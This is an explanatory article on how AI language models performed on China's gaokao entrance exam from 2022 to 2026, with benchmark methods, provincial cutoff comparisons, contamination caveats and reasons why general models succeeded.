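Language models did well in English first. In *reStructured Pre-training* (2022), Weizhe Yuan and Pengfei Liu reported that their model, Qin, scored 134 out of 150 on that June's English exam, compared with 108 for OpenAI's GPT-3. This was a high score on a new exam, but in only one subject.

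Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, extended the tests to all the main subjects. Their collection, GAOKAO-Bench, contains 2,811 questions from the national papers of 2010 to 2022. A program checked the 1,781 questions with fixed answers. Two teachers marked each of the other 1,030, and the researchers averaged their marks. To get a total out of 750, they worked out the points for each subject as

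R₁M₁ + R₂M₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are the model's success rates on fixed-answer and written questions, and M₁ and M₂ are the points those questions carry in a real exam.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 447 in science and 485 in liberal arts. The June version scored slightly lower, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 300 and 368. These totals combine questions from 13 years of exam papers, so no single admission cutoff applies to them, but 485 would have been above the 2017 liberal-arts cutoff in Qinghai and below the one in Chongqing. GPT-4 earned 88% of the points on written English questions and 24% to 28% on written mathematics.

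GAOKAO-Bench fails the second condition because every exam paper in it is older than GPT-4. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the fixed-answer questions from June 2023. The March version's success rate was 69.8% on these newer questions, down from 72.2%, and the June version's was 71.0%, down from 71.6%. Contamination therefore seems to have added little to GPT-4's score on fixed-answer questions, although the check did not cover written answers.

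### The new papers of June 2024

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested seven AI models on the 2024 gaokao papers in Chinese, mathematics and English. They averaged 67% in Chinese, 81% in English and 36% in mathematics, according to Asia News Network's *AI scores high in China’s ‘gaokao’ language tests, low in math* (2024). Qwen2-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest, with 303 out of 420. All seven failed mathematics, Liu Xiaojie (2024) reported in *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China’s College Entrance Math Test*.

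*GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) then added the other subjects. Apart from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May, the researchers used only models whose weights (the numbers that define a trained network) could be downloaded before 6 June. Nobody could have adjusted those models after seeing the exam. The 54 examiners did not know that the answers came from machines, and at least three reviewed each question. The researchers left images out of the Chinese, mathematics and English papers but included them in the other subjects for models that could read them.

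On the New Curriculum papers, Qwen2-72B scored 546 in liberal arts and GPT-4o scored 531. Henan, which used these papers, had a liberal-arts line of 521, according to Auckland University of Technology's list for applicants, *Gaokao Entry Scores 2024*. In science the best total was 468.5, well below Henan's line of 511.

Five other provinces used a set called National Paper A. The table compares their lines with Qwen2-72B's totals of 516 in liberal arts and 488 in science. The liberal-arts total leaves out politics, so it is out of 650, not 750.

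| Province | Liberal-arts line | Qwen2-72B (516) | Science line | Qwen2-72B (488) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 529 | 13 below | 539 | 51 below |
| Inner Mongolia | 478 | 38 above | 471 | 17 above |
| Ningxia | 496 | 20 above | 432 | 56 above |
| Shaanxi | 488 | 28 above | 475 | 13 above |
| Qinghai | 440 | 76 above | 398 | 90 above |

Without the 30 listening points, Qwen2-72B would still have cleared both lines in Qinghai, the liberal-arts line in Inner Mongolia and the science line in Ningxia. It received only text, a handicap on questions with figures. GPT-4o received the figures in the science subjects, and its science total of 485.5, or 455.5 without listening, also beat the lines in Ningxia and Qinghai.

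These are the first known results to clear a first-tier line under reasonably fair conditions. They don't show whether Liu Qingfeng's forecast of beating 80% of candidates came true, because the models passed by modest margins in most places and failed in Sichuan. Mathematics held them back, with a highest mark of 95 out of 150, below the 105 that AI-MATHS scored on a different paper in 2017.

### Did the 2024 scores reflect real ability?

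Lei and colleagues doubted it. A student who can solve hard questions can nearly always solve easy ones, and psychologists describe this pattern with the Rasch model. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)),

where θ is the student's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If the question is two units easier, it rises to 88%.

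The language models did not follow this curve. Their success depended only weakly on difficulty, and they did well on some questions but badly on others that were equally hard. The fit had an R² of −0.23, meaning it predicted scores less accurately than using the average score for every question. Some of the mistakes would be odd in a good student. One model invented a classical poem, and another copied a whole passage when the question asked for a short summary.

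The mathematics marks fit this account less well. On the New Curriculum paper, GPT-4o earned 35 of the 40 points for single-choice questions but only 22 of the 77 for worked solutions. The worked-solution questions are generally harder, so difficulty, or at least the length of the reasoning, evidently mattered there.

The evidence that examiners marked inconsistently is also weaker than it first appears. Lei and colleagues report that examiners were too inconsistent in over 32% of cases, counting scores more than one standard deviation from the average as inconsistent, but about 32% of scores in any normal distribution lie that far out. The rates of up to 41% in politics are more suggestive, but they give no comparable figure for students' answers. A more specific problem is that models often reached the right answer through faulty steps, which makes it hard to decide how many points the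 steps deserve.

These are good reasons not to treat a model's 531 as equivalent to a student's. They matter less for deciding when AI reached the milestone, because Liu's forecast was about marks.

### June 2025: far above the line

By the next gaokao, Chinese companies were treating their own chatbots as a cheating risk. Users who sent Alibaba's Qwen a photo of a test paper got a message that the service was frozen during exam hours from 7 to 10 June, Fortune (2025) reported. Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, also rejected such a photo.

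Mathematics was no longer the weak subject. The technology site besthub.dev describes a test of seven models on 13 short-answer questions, apparently from the 2025 national paper, with the internet and code execution switched off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all of them correctly. The two lowest-scoring models, Qwen-3 and OpenAI's o3, each missed one fill-in-the-blank question, normally worth 5 points, on a test totalling 68. GPT-4o had earned 70% on the same kinds of question a year earlier. The testers typed the questions in as text and dropped one that needed a diagram, so the result is evidence of calculation and reasoning but not of reading figures.

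ByteDance itself ran the fullest test that year. *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes how its research team gave five models the exam papers that Shandong's candidates had taken. These were the national papers in Chinese, mathematics and English, and the province's own papers in the other subjects. A program marked the closed questions, and people checked its marking. Two experienced gaokao markers from leading high schools graded the anonymous written answers, which then went through further rounds of review. Four models received text and images, while the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 received only text.

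ByteDance's Seed1.6-Thinking scored 683 in liberal arts, the best of the five, and 648 in science, where it came second. Shandong's first-tier line was 521, according to AUT's *Gaokao Tier 1 Scores 2025*. Even without the listening points, the model would have exceeded the line by 132 points in liberal arts and 97 in science.

However, Seed1.6's result is weaker evidence than those of the other four models, which are older. According to Yicai Global (2025), ByteDance released Seed1.6 on 11 June, the day after the exam period ended. There is no sign that the company trained it on the new papers, but the release date doesn't rule this out. The version labels of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and o3 carry dates between 16 April and 5 June, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Since Seed1.6 came second in science, one of these older models must have scored more than 648. It was probably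 Gemini, which ByteDance Seed singles out for its handling of images and its lead in chemistry.

That result meets most of the conditions. It covers six subjects, the model predated the exam, and experienced markers graded anonymous answers. ByteDance Seed, which ran the test, does not mention internet access. It also had a product to promote, although that gave it little reason to inflate a competitor's score. Shandong rescales candidates' marks in the three optional subjects by rank, so a student with the same answers would have received a somewhat different total. The margin of more than 120 points is large enough to allow for such errors. June 2025 is therefore the safest date for when AI reached the score Liu had promised.

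AI在线's *Dou Bao AI's Gaokao Score Reaches the Threshold for Tsinghua and Peking* claimed that a score of 683 was enough for China's two most selective universities. ByteDance Seed claimed only that its scores passed the historical thresholds of most universities in Project 985, a state programme for 39 leading institutions. Most of those are much easier to enter than Peking or Tsinghua.

The first copies of the papers had blurred diagrams, which lowered all the models' scores in chemistry and biology. When ByteDance Seed repeated those two subjects with sharper images, Seed1.6's science total rose to 676. (The team puts the gain at 30 points, although the two totals differ by 28.) The second attempt is a less reliable test because more time had passed since the exam.

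### June 2026: among the top scorers

In 2026, Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) tested eight models on that year's gaokao papers for Guangdong (*广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first place in the physics stream, which also included chemistry and biology, with 708. Spark X2 was also the only model to pass 700 in the history stream. Guangdong's science cutoff was 532 in 2024 and 534 in 2025, so the 2026 cutoff is very unlikely to have been close to 708.

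According to the newspaper, a score of 708 put both models among the candidates whose exact results Guangdong withholds. Provinces do this for a small group of top scorers to discourage schools from advertising them. Students in that group can normally choose between Peking and Tsinghua universities.

Two experienced teachers independently marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. Each model answered once, with the same prompts and its reasoning mode at the highest setting, and nobody edited the output. The testers assembled the exam papers from several versions circulating online. They had no complete copy of Guangdong's geography paper, so they used Shandong's, which affects the history-stream totals but not the score of 708.

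The test's main weakness is that the models may have found the answers online. The newspaper used their web versions, which can often search the internet, and does not say whether search was off. It published the results on 24 June, by which time answers were easy to find. *顶级AI“参加”高考，分数能否够上清北* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the portal Sina (新浪网), argues that such tests are valid only on the day the papers appear.

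Some of the marks suggest that the models were working the problems out. Spark X2 lost 2 of the 17 points on the hardest mathematics question because it used notation from university mathematics, which an answer copied from a school website would probably have avoided. Other models skipped steps or lost track of the argument in long derivations. A search engine also can't supply an original essay, and the eight models' essays scored between 53 and 57 out of 60.

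Models scored lower in other tests. According to the commentary on Sina, one blogger tested 12 models on Chinese and mathematics, and their combined scores ranged from 242 to 256 out of 300. At the same rate, they would score 605 to 640 on the whole exam. That is above every first-tier line on AUT's 2025 list, the highest of which was Zhejiang's 592, but probably too low for Peking or Tsinghua. In a second trial, 13 models scored between 99 and 144 in mathematics alone. The commentator suspected that the instructions were inadequate.

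At the other extreme, Zhidx (智东西) reported in *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored a perfect 150 in mathematics and 142 in Chinese on the national papers. A week later, the mathematics educator Wu Kang predicted in Yangcheng Evening News that AI would get full marks on an ordinary gaokao mathematics paper in about a year.

Essay marks varied with the test. For a story in the *STAR Market Daily*, a former Chinese teacher marked six models' answers to Shanghai's 2026 essay question, which is worth 70 points. DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 66, Alibaba's Qwen got 58 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came last with 53, as unwire.hk (2026) reported. Qwen wrote the best essay in the Guangdong test. With so few markers and one essay per model, small differences between models mean little.

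The score of 708 is the first with a good claim to the Peking or Tsinghua level. This claim is weaker than the one for the first-tier line because the margin is narrower and the test may have allowed web searches.

### Why general models succeeded

The developers of AI-MATHS had to anticipate what an exam might contain and write it down as templates and rules. A language model learns most of this from its training text. To predict the next word across millions of documents, it has to learn a good deal about grammar, history and how people set out an argument. It also learns the everyday words and facts that AI-MATHS lacked.

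Seed1.6 could take every exam paper because ByteDance Seed had trained it on a broad range of material, first web pages, books, academic papers and code, and later a mixture of text and images. The same network wrote the essay, answered the history questions and solved the equations. The 863 project, by contrast, had relied on separate methods for different subjects.

The results of 2023 and 2024 had shown that training on general text was not enough for mathematics. A model that predicts plausible words can write a fluent essay more easily than a correct ten-step derivation, in which one mistake makes the answer wrong. Developers therefore trained models to write out long reasoning before answering. Seed1.6-Thinking produced many candidate answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and puzzles, and a second model scored them. Further training made the model more likely to give the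 kinds of answer that scored well. The model could learn through practice which lines of reasoning worked, so the developers did not have to write a rule for each theorem.

Some of these systems were still trained specifically on exam questions. The Shanghai laboratory built WQX, one of the models in the 2024 test, by training an existing language model on 17.5 million exam questions and over a gigabyte of text from academic books. WQX scored 531.5 in liberal arts on the New Curriculum papers, less than Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2-72B. A model therefore did not need specialised training to reach a first-tier score, although the web pages and books that general models learn from also contain many past exam questions.
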